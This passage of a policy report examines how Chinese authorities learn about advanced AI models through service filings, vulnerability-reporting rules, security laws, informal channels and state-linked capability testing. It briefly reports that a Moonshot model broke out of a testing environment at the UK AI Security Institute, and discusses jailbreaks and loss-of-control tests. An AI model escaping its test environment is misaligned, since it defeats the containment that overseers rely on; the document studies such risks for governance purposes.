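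The Decoder also mentions a Fudan University laboratory that rated the "safety compliance" of ByteDance's chatbot at 66.4%, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. ByteDance reportedly led the field in replacing problematic answers in real time, yet its score was far below the 90% that the standard now requires. The laboratory's score and the standard's threshold may not measure the same thing, but the gap suggests how much a score depends on who chooses the questions and judges the answers.

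Both accounts are more than two years old. Since they were written, the draft technical requirements have become a national standard, and the CAC has regularly published figures for a lighter procedure that covers applications built on models it has already accepted. The CAC has also started listing services that run on phones. The standard requires these services to have a safety module that keeps logs and can upload or at least export them, so the provider can trace what a model produced on a user's device.

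Enforcement has also grown. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reported in July 2026 that a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Many of those products may have had problems other than a missing filing. But there were nearly nine times as many of them as filed services and registered applications combined at the end of June, which suggests that many AI products had been operating without close supervision.

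None of these changes is a published move towards testing what models can do. Officials could have added such questions to their private tests since 2024, perhaps prompted by the newer guidance on extreme risks, but there is no sign of this in the standard that companies use to prepare for the filing.

### Registration or a licence?

Scholars disagree about whether the filing and testing requirements amount to a licensing system. The answer affects how much leverage officials have over a company that wants to withhold information.

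Bit Wise quotes two opposing views on whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, wrote that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

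The text of the Measures favours Zhang's description. It creates no licence for generative AI, and Article 23 requires a permit only where another law or administrative regulation does. It also lacks much of what would be expected of a licensing system, such as criteria for refusing an application or a way to challenge a refusal.

Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's description, at least for public services with their own model. Many interviewees said the large-model filing was much harder than the ordinary algorithm filing. Bit Wise concludes that regulators clearly get access before deployment and can stop a product from going online if they're unhappy with it. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Pi and colleagues go further, writing that it is illegal to deploy a service without a filing number.

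Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating several procedures as one. A company that calls an accepted model through an API only has to register its application with the local cyberspace office. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a simpler process, mainly for record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand, which is close to what Zhang describes. Our hypothetical company has trained its own model, so it would face something closer to what Sheehan describes.

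Unlike applicants for an ordinary licence, companies rarely receive a clear "no". One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can adjust its model and try again. Some companies may stay in this loop for a long time. The CAC publishes only its acceptances, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Without those models, the share would be about 56%, assuming none of them had filed, and some of the remaining companies may not have applied yet.

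"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of the large-model filing as it worked in 2024. The evidence comes from a few anonymous lawyers, one of whom said the CAC was already struggling with the volume. The agency was considering whether to reserve the full process for higher-risk models. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs. If officials have since moved most services onto a lighter process, Zhang's description may fit better now than it did when Bit Wise did its interviews.

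### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes running totals every few months. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting those additions gives the totals for the end of 2024. Digital Policy Alert has two notices titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), one covering January to February 2026 and the other March to April. The mid-year totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest totals are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

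| Date | Services filed with the central CAC | Applications registered locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Since the end of 2024, the number of filed services has roughly quadrupled and the number of registered applications has grown about ninefold. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications and the central CAC accepted 133 services. Much of the growth thus comes from companies that build on somebody else's model, and officials probably learn little new about that model from these companies' registrations.

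These figures are separate from the 5,822 entries in the older algorithm registry. They count services, not models, and a company can file several services based on the same model. Many of the models will be far from the frontier, and perhaps a few dozen of the 1,245 services matter to anyone worried about strategic surprise. The published lists do not sort services by capability, so officials would need other information to know which ones deserve close attention.

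In September and October the central CAC accepted roughly three services per working day. Examining each one thoroughly would require many specialist staff, so the provincial offices or outside institutions probably do most of the examining. The workload is uneven across provinces. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), companies in the capital accounted for about 30% of the national total in January. Beijing's municipal office has therefore had far more practice than most, and a company elsewhere may deal with officials who have seen few advanced models.

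### Models that officials may not see

The largest gap comes from Article 2. If the Hangzhou company trains a much stronger model and uses it only internally, for example to write code or help train the next model, the Measures do not apply to that model. The company has no duty under the Measures to mention it in a filing, and Article 19 covers only inspections of generative AI services. Officials may still hear of the model through informal contacts, but they would get no early warning from the filing, even though such a model may be the one that matters most for national security.

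Research systems are outside the scope for the same reason. A university or state laboratory can build a model, test it and publish a paper without filing anything, as long as it does not offer a service to the public. The state has other ways to learn about these projects, particularly if it funds them.

It is less clear whether developers of open-weight models have to file, because the Measures don't mention such models. Article 2 covers the provision of *services* that generate content. On a literal reading, a developer that only uploads its weights to a download site would not have to file, though anyone who then used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would. A regulator could argue for a broader reading, and a prudent company might ask before publishing. In practice the gap is smaller, since companies such as DeepSeek also run their own chatbots and have to file those, but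 they don't have to file the chatbot before releasing the weights.

Updates could be an even more common gap. Under the 2022 rules, to which Article 17 refers, a company reports changes to its filing within ten working days after they occur. The national standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important upgrade, but the company carries it out in-house. A company with an accepted chatbot might therefore replace the underlying model with a far more capable one and tell the CAC afterwards. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one filed service, although more than 1,000 were on the list and Chinese developers release new versions frequently. Companies may be filing major new models as new services, most upgrades may not alter the information that the CAC publishes, or many upgrades may go unexamined.

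Foreign models are almost entirely beyond the reach of this process. Article 20 lets the CAC arrange technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. The government learns nothing about what a model can do by blocking it.

Even for a model that goes through the whole process, the standard tests the wrong things if the aim is to avoid strategic surprise. None of its 31 risks is the ability to break into computer systems, help someone build a biological weapon or act without human control. An answer containing attack code might count as "endangering national security", but a model passes by refusing to give one, so a model with excellent hacking skills that refuses would get the same score as a model with no hacking skills. The standard does require companies to look for security flaws and hidden backdoors, but only in their own software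 and models.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues similarly conclude that current Chinese measures mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophic risks. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks, and that developers commit in advance to safety measures that would apply once a model reached specified levels of dangerous capability. They also take the numerical thresholds in the standard as a sign that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. The thresholds do show that regulators will set numerical pass marks, but this inference goes too far because every mark concerns the content of answers or data.

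The CAC could nevertheless add capability tests to the existing procedure without building a new system, because it already has a filing channel, test accounts and the power to delay a public launch. Finding people who can run the tests would be harder. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills, according to Zhang and colleagues, but has not published the results. The standard does not require the company to include them in a filing.

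## Duties to report software flaws and assist security agencies

Chinese officials learn little about a model's hacking abilities from the AI filings. They could learn more through cybersecurity and intelligence laws, which cover AI companies because these companies make software, run networks and hold data. One set of rules gives a company two days to tell the MIIT about a security flaw in its product, and the MSS can probably see at least some of these reports. Other laws let security agencies demand help or data, but the wording is so broad that specialists disagree about how much the laws require.

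### Who has to report a flaw

A software vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit, for instance to steal files or take over a machine. It is most useful to an attacker before the product's maker has fixed it. In July 2021 the MIIT, the CAC and the police ministry issued joint rules on vulnerabilities, effective 1 September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), another note from the law firm Han Kun, groups the duties in these rules by who must carry them out.

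| Who | Main duties | Report to the MIIT within two days? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers of hardware or software products | Verify and fix flaws; warn suppliers and users | Yes, for flaws in their own products |
| Network operators | Verify and repair flaws in their own systems | No |
| People and organisations that look for, collect or publish flaws | Don't publish before a fix; don't give undisclosed flaws to anyone abroad except the product's provider | No |
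| Everyone else | Don't exploit flaws, or illegally collect, sell or publish them | No, but the rules encourage it |

The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* and the law firm Garrigues also place the two-day duty on the companies that supply a product. Other descriptions are broader. Chambers assigns it to network operators, which the Cybersecurity Law defines as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, and that would include almost any company with a website. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover. The narrower version is more convincing, because the rules *encourage* outside finders to report, which would be unnecessary if those finders were already required to.

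Regulators may expect more than the text requires, though. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool that Alibaba doesn't own. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) takes this as a sign that companies also have to report flaws they find in other people's code. But if Alibaba Cloud used Log4j in its own products, as seems likely, the ordinary duty may have applied anyway.

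According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a report to the MIIT includes the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope. The list doesn't mention source code or a working attack, but a skilled attacker can often build an attack from a good technical description.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or whose violation has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. That is a small amount for a leading AI company, and losing a regulator's goodwill probably matters more.

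### How a report can reach the MSS

*Sleight of hand*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is the main public study of where the reports go. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't see the reports themselves. The MIIT's platform admits only Chinese citizens with a Chinese phone number, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. They worked instead from the rules, the platform's help pages, procurement documents and the lists of companies that belong to China's various vulnerability databases. From these they reconstructed the following route:

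1. A company reports a flaw to the MIIT's platform.
2. The MIIT passes it to the police ministry and to the emergency response centre CNCERT.
3. CNCERT runs an older database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), which distributes data to partner organisations for use in their security services.
4. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau. Another is Beijing Topsec, which Cary and Del Rosso describe as a known military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

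The 2021 rules require the second step. The evidence for the later steps is the CNVD's charter and its list of partners. These are good evidence that the MSS office has access, but they don't show which reports it receives, how quickly it receives them, or whether anyone uses them for hacking. Cary and Del Rosso infer such use from the partners' other work, arguing that organisations with offensive missions would be negligent to ignore such a resource.

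The MSS also collects flaws more directly through a separate database it runs, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), whose corporate partners must supply flaws every year. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws, five of them critical. The database had 151 partners in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements for all the partners and calculated that they employ at least 1,190 researchers and provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which 141 are critical. These totals are based on quotas, and outsiders can't check how many flaws the partners actually deliver because the database doesn't credit any flaws to them.

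The two systems overlap. Of 103 companies on the membership lists for the MIIT's databases, 48 also contribute to the MSS's database. The 2021 rules also encourage outsiders who find flaws to report them to four places, including the MSS's database. So the MSS may learn of a flaw without waiting for CNCERT to pass it on.

China's main cybersecurity statute appears to restrict what officials may do with the reports. Article 32 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2016), as amended in October 2025, requires that information the CAC and other departments obtain through their cybersecurity duties be used only to maintain cybersecurity. On a plain reading, this rules out using a reported flaw to break into a foreign network. But it is hard to see who would enforce the rule against the MSS, or how outsiders would learn of a violation.

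### Evidence that hackers use the reports

The best evidence of Chinese intelligence using reported flaws comes from before 2021. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed publication dates in the MSS's database and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the MSS then removed the historical data from the website. But companies had reported those flaws voluntarily, so this is better evidence of the MSS's habits than of the effect of compulsory reporting.

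Cary and Del Rosso also found that the CNVD published far fewer flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, after the rules took effect. It had published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, but published only ten in 2022. They argue that if the MIIT had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the manufacturers would have released fixes and the CNVD would then have published the flaws. They conclude that the MIIT was probably not passing the reports on. One foreign company told them that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry but receiving no reports in return, and that it was receiving far fewer reports of flaws from China than before.

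That is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers may have stopped looking for these flaws, or stopped reporting them, when publication rules became stricter. Officials may also have published less because they feared foreign hackers would read the database.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state-linked groups were using more zero-days, meaning flaws that the product's maker had not yet fixed, and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data is not enough to show a trend. Recorded Future (2023) later found Chinese state-sponsored groups sharing malware and methods of attack, and judged that China's wider policy on vulnerabilities had "likely" helped make this possible. Both companies see a great deal of hacking, but neither traced a specific attack to a flaw reported under the rules.

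CNCERT's only reply to the study was to refer the researchers to its press-release website. That neither confirms nor denies anything.

The system may also help China defend itself. Cary and Del Rosso think the MIIT's platform probably makes attacks easier to detect if security companies can see the reports, but could not confirm that companies have this access. A team connected to the platform helps mobile app developers fix their products. The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, shifted its focus from Western products towards Chinese ones in 2023, which Lawfare links to China's effort to depend less on foreign technology.

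Cary and Del Rosso are sceptical of the defensive explanation because companies usually fix flaws quickly. They cite nine days between report and fix in 2018–2019. A government that hears of a flaw on the second day would have only about a week to protect anyone. The short window also makes the flaw less valuable to attackers, although they benefit from the fact that many users install fixes late.

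The study makes a strong case that the MSS has access to flaws reported under the 2021 rules. MSS hackers likely use these flaws, but this is unproven.

### Flaws in AI products and flaws found by AI

The rules cover software products in general, so they seem to include an AI company's app and the server software that runs its model. If an attacker can trick an AI agent into revealing another user's files, the agent's developer would very probably have to report the flaw within two days.

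Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training and, for example, explain how to make a weapon. It exposes a defect in the model but doesn't necessarily give anyone access to a computer or its data. A regulator could call it a security vulnerability, but a company could reasonably argue otherwise.

A model's skill at hacking other systems is not a flaw in the model, so a Chinese company could build an equivalent of Mythos without having to report it to the MIIT under these rules. The company might, however, have to report the flaws that the model finds.

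That depends on whose product contains the flaw. The hypothetical Hangzhou company from the previous section might use its new model to search a large body of code for flaws, with the following results.

| Location of the flaw | What the text requires | What seems likely in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own chatbot | A report to the MIIT within two days | The company reports it |
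| An open-source component inside the chatbot | A report, because the company's own product is affected, and a warning to the component's supplier | The company reports it, especially after the Log4j case |
| Another Chinese company's product | No report; the rules encourage one | A cautious company might report it anyway |
| A foreign company's product | No report; the Hangzhou company may tell the foreign provider but nobody else abroad | If the foreign provider does business in China, it may have to report the flaw itself |

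The second column follows from Duan and Xie's summary, although they wrote it before AI models could find flaws on this scale. The third column is inference. Because of the restriction on sharing abroad, a Chinese developer doesn't seem free to send undisclosed flaws its model finds to a foreign AI safety institute, even for defensive purposes.

The two-day limit is hard to apply to flaws found by AI tools, which can produce thousands of suspected flaws at once, many of which may be false alarms. Providers must verify a suspected flaw immediately and report it within two days, but it is unclear whether the two days start when the tool flags the flaw or when the provider verifies it. A company could gain a lot of time by counting from verification.

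In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 presented an AI tool for finding software vulnerabilities, which its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called "China's version of Mythos". The company said that the tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. The rest may also be real, since the authorities may not have received or finished checking them. Reuters could not verify the figures, according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If the figures are right, the Chinese state has already received at least 105 flaws found by AI.

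Before releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the AI developer Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems, according to the Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson. Their article doesn't mention any report to the MIIT. The text of the rules would not have required one if the flaws were all in other companies' products.

Reports of individual flaws could still give the government some warning about a model. If one developer suddenly reported hundreds of serious flaws, an official might suspect that it had built something new. But the details that SESEC lists don't include the tool that found the flaw, so the official would have to notice the pattern and ask.

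Some people in the Chinese state would know what to look for in reports of software flaws. In 2017 China began holding contests for software that finds and exploits flaws automatically, and a team from the military's National University of Defense Technology won the first one. By 2021, according to CSET's *Robot Hacking Games*, a laboratory under the military's Equipment Development Department was hosting its own contest. It is unknown whether these experts see the MIIT's reports.

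### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Companies also have to report cybersecurity incidents, such as successful break-ins. Article 27 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to have an emergency plan and, when an incident occurs, to activate the plan, limit the damage and report to the authorities. The CAC's incident-reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set reporting deadlines for the three most serious of four grades of incident.

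| Network operator | Deadline | First report goes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | One hour | The department that oversees the sector, and the police |
| Central Party and state bodies and organisations under them | Two hours | The cyberspace office of the central department concerned |
| Other operators | Four hours | The provincial cyberspace office |

For the two most serious grades, the provincial office has one more hour to inform the CAC in Beijing. The operator must submit a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

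If hackers stole the weights of a private AI developer's best model, the developer would probably have to tell the provincial office, usually within four hours. Officials might then learn that the model existed, but not necessarily what it could do.

A dangerous test result doesn't trigger the duty to report if it harms no network or data. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It did not try to attack other companies' websites. The escape was an important sign of what the model could do, but Moonshot would have had little reason to report it as an incident in China. If the model had broken into a Chinese company's servers, the company would probably have had to report the intrusion, perhaps without knowing that an AI system was responsible.

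### Powers to demand help or data

The rules on flaws and incidents require companies to report without being asked. Under three other laws, a security agency normally has to ask first. The table lists the relevant articles. The technical-assistance duty in the Cybersecurity Law was Article 28 until the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, and is now Article 30.

| Provision | Who must help | With what | Limits in the text |
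| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | All organisations and citizens | Support for intelligence work, and keeping its secrets | "In accordance with law" |
| National Intelligence Law, Article 14 | Any relevant department, organisation or citizen | Necessary support, assistance or cooperation | The agency must be conducting lawful intelligence work |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Relevant organisations and individuals | Data | National security or a criminal investigation; "strict approval procedures" |
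| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Network operators | Technical support and assistance | National security or a criminal investigation |

Du and Yu (2020) give the wording of Article 14 in their summary of the Intelligence Law.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law seems to be the best legal basis for demanding a model's weights. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which clearly includes a file of weights. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law would fit better if an agency wanted a company's engineers to run the model or explain how it works.

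The approval procedures in Article 35 could restrain security agencies. They appeared in the 2020 draft as Article 32, and DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* described them as a possible step towards limiting the broad power in Article 14 of the Intelligence Law. But Article 35 leaves the procedures to other state regulations and doesn't mention a court. A company that receives a request may have no way to check whether the agency followed the procedures.

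The amended Cybersecurity Law also has a new article on AI, Article 20. It promises state support for research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't require companies to disclose anything, but later rules could use it as a basis for such a duty.

### Two readings of the Intelligence Law

American officials generally read these laws as giving the Chinese state almost unlimited power over companies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, warned that the laws expand Beijing's legal grounds for accessing data that American companies hold in China, and may compel those companies' Chinese employees to assist intelligence work. Others share at least part of this concern. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and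 open-ended". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper on the Government of Canada's website, says that citizens have a duty to cooperate with intelligence and security agencies.

This reading rests on three articles. Article 7 applies to everyone, Article 10 lets agencies use "necessary" means both in China and abroad, and Article 14 lets them decide what help they need. None of the three provides a way to refuse.

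Jeremy Daum disagrees in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (China Law Translate, 2024). He thinks it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law provides penalties only for obstructing intelligence work. That work must also be "in accordance with law", which could include China's privacy legislation.

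Daum's argument about the meaning of "intelligence" matters most for AI. The law doesn't define the word, so he looks to Article 11, which says agencies should collect information about conduct that endangers China's national security or interests and has some foreign involvement, so that they can stop, prevent or punish it. On this reading, a Chinese company's own model isn't an obvious subject for intelligence work. But an agency could want the model's weights as a *tool* for such work, and providing them might count as "support" under Article 14.

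But Daum accepts that a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from a security agency such as the MSS, whatever the statute requires. So the two sides disagree less about whether the company would comply than about whether the Intelligence Law is the reason.

The broad reading probably better predicts how a developer in Hangzhou would respond if MSS officers asked for its model. The developer needs the CAC to accept its next chatbot and must cooperate with inspections under the Interim Measures, so it has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the state. Daum's reading is more useful for predicting what companies do when nobody has asked. Nothing in the four articles clearly requires a developer to tell the MSS that its new model is unusually good at hacking. An agency has to suspect that such a model exists before it can demand it, which limits how well these powers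 protect against strategic surprise.

### Has a developer handed over its weights?

There appears to be no public record of a Chinese AI developer giving unreleased weights to a security agency under these laws. The lack of a record is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Article 7 requires people to keep any intelligence work secrets they know. A company that had handed over its weights could not lawfully announce it.

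*Sleight of hand* also claims that the vulnerability rules sometimes make it easier for the state to get into companies' internal code repositories. Cary and Del Rosso base this mainly on the MIIT's repair service for mobile apps, which they say raises questions about how far officials are involved in a company's code. They leave open whether this involvement extends beyond mobile apps. Even if it does, a code repository need not contain a model's weights.

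Security agencies have often had no need to ask companies for model weights, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released them openly. This may be changing. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest model in its flagship Qwen series, and that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of recent models. Tencent did so before it released Hy4. If a company keeps a more capable version for itself, a security agency has a reason to ask for weights that it could once have downloaded.

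### Informal channels

Officials can also learn about a company through people who work there or deal with it regularly. The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever there are three or more full members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. Every large Chinese AI developer probably has a Party organisation, whose members could tell the Party about an important new model. How often they pass on technical information is unknown.

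The state also owns small stakes in some technology companies. In 2021, a state-backed entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. A director can ask questions that an ordinary investor with 1% could not. But board papers are more likely to cover budgets and product launches than the results of a hacking test, so the director's influence may matter more than the information the seat provides.

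Founders can brief senior leaders directly at meetings, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng could have done at the premier's symposium in January 2025. Founders can quickly explain what a filing omits, but they also have good reasons to exaggerate their company's progress when they want support and to play down its risks when they fear regulation.

Travel restrictions can help a government gather information as well as stop it from leaving. In 2017 China's police ministry stopped security researchers from attending foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for revealing flaws in widely used products. One Chinese company, Beijing Chaitin, then said it would prioritize sending flaws to the database run by the MSS. The restriction seems to have directed at least some discoveries to Chinese intelligence without any law requiring companies to report them.

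The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. If the report is accurate, officials probably learn more from these interviews about American laboratories than about unreleased models in China. Researchers who travel less may also learn less about the frontier, and so have less to tell the government.

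## State-linked testing for dangerous capabilities

Several institutes close to the Chinese state test AI models for dangerous capabilities. At least one of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has rated Chinese models as high risk. But developers don't seem to have a clear legal duty to let these institutes test their models for hacking, biological or loss-of-control risks before release. An institute can test an open-weight model without permission, but to test an unreleased one it would need the developer's consent or the help of an agency that can compel the developer.

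### The institutes and their links to the state

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, held its launch event alongside an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based partly on dozens of interviews, concluded that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and it also advised the government.

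CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions that lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. They say the government supports the association, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though they call the exact relationship unclear. A developer could therefore probably refuse a request from CnAISDA without breaking any rule, but it might not want to offend people who advise the leadership.

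CnAISDA is not a testing body, but it has had some influence on companies since its launch. In July 2025 it convened a session at the World AI Conference where Chinese developers updated their voluntary safety commitments. Its diplomatic role may be shrinking. Geopolitechs predicted that a new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names that organisation as an authoritative platform for international cooperation, which fits the prediction.

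The testing happens in its member institutes. Singer and colleagues name three that had done substantial work on safety evaluations by mid-2025: CAICT, which is linked to the MIIT; Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute; and the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their evaluations check content, for example whether a model's answers harm China's national image. Others resemble foreign tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality and nature of this work is "sometimes unclear".

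Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, sits under the MIIT and offers testing services to the military industry. It has little connection to AI, so Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to coordinate or to represent industrial development interests.

The coalition structure spares the government from choosing among rival institutes, but it also leaves no single team responsible for telling the leadership what the best models can do. CAICT's findings have an obvious route to the MIIT. It is less clear who in government would receive a worrying result from Shanghai AI Laboratory, or how quickly.

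Security agencies may also do their own testing. Sheehan's guide to the Chinese bureaucracy lists the Ministry of State Security (MSS) as a participant in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. Its head, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. If the MSS has tested Chinese models for cyber capabilities, it would have little reason to publish the results.

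### CAICT's test of fifteen code models

In November 2025 CAICT published a report on AI security that included an evaluation of fifteen code-generation models from the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. CAICT rated two of the models as high risk. Zhang and colleagues, who summarise the report, say one of its concerns was the "success rate for non-professionals in generating complete attack code".

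This is closer to a capability test than anything in the national standard for generative AI services. It measures whether someone without hacking skills could get a working attack out of the model, which is the kind of misuse governments worry about. But the measure combines how well the model can write attack code with how often it agrees to try.

Two invented models show why this matters. Model A writes working attack code 80% of the time when it cooperates, but refuses 90% of such requests. Model B succeeds only 30% of the time but refuses just 10% of requests. If refusals are unrelated to the difficulty of the task, a novice's success rates would be

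Model A: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%

Model B: 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%

Model B looks more than three times as dangerous, although Model A is much better at writing attacks. If Model A's weights are public, somebody could train it to stop refusing, and its success rate would rise towards 80%. An official who wants to avoid strategic surprise needs to know that higher rate. The two high-risk ratings may therefore reflect weak safeguards more than unusual skill, but readers cannot tell which from the summary.

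It also leaves unclear how CAICT got access to the models. All three developers have released open-weight models, so CAICT could have downloaded them or used a public interface without the developers' help. There is no indication that it tested unreleased versions. If it used public models, the state learned about their abilities no earlier than the public could have.

The test also covered only part of the cyber risk. Mythos alarmed governments because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, which goes beyond helping a beginner write an attack. A model could do badly at one of these tasks and well at the other. Evaluating code models would reveal little about biological weapons or about whether a model might evade human control.

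A later state-led effort may not fill the gap. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. The concerns it names are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but a model could score perfectly on tests for both and still be very good at hacking.

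### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory set out the fuller plan for measuring dangerous capabilities in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. It covers cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control, and is meant as a template for developers to adopt.

According to Zhang and colleagues, it defines two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning. When a model approaches one, the developer should add protective measures and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

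For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework recommends checking for this with two existing sets of questions. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench tests skills used in biology research, such as interpreting laboratory protocols. Both are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but a model that scores well may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

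The timing of the tests may be more useful to a government than their content. Under the framework, developers should assess risk before training and both before and after deployment. The pre-training assessment relies on scaling laws, which let a developer estimate a model's performance from the data and computing power used to train it. An official who saw such a forecast could learn of a likely capability months before the model existed. However, the framework is voluntary, and a developer could follow all of it without telling the government anything.

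### Do developers have to cooperate?

Seventeen Chinese developers, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to test their own models before and after release, including by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The version updated at CnAISDA's session in July 2025 added a pledge to strengthen assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. Zhang and colleagues read the new wording as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

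None of the pledges they quote involves giving test results to the state or letting a state institute do the testing. Companies also publish little. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results in the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), relaying a Reuters report on the study, gives these figures:

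| | Releases | Share of all releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases examined | 857 | 100% |
| With published safety results for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With results available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

SemiAnalysis counted only numbers or substantive findings about a specific model, not general statements that a company tests for safety. These results could also concern harmful outputs, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy or refusals, so the number of published tests for dangerous capabilities may be well below 31. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions, which probably lowered the share.

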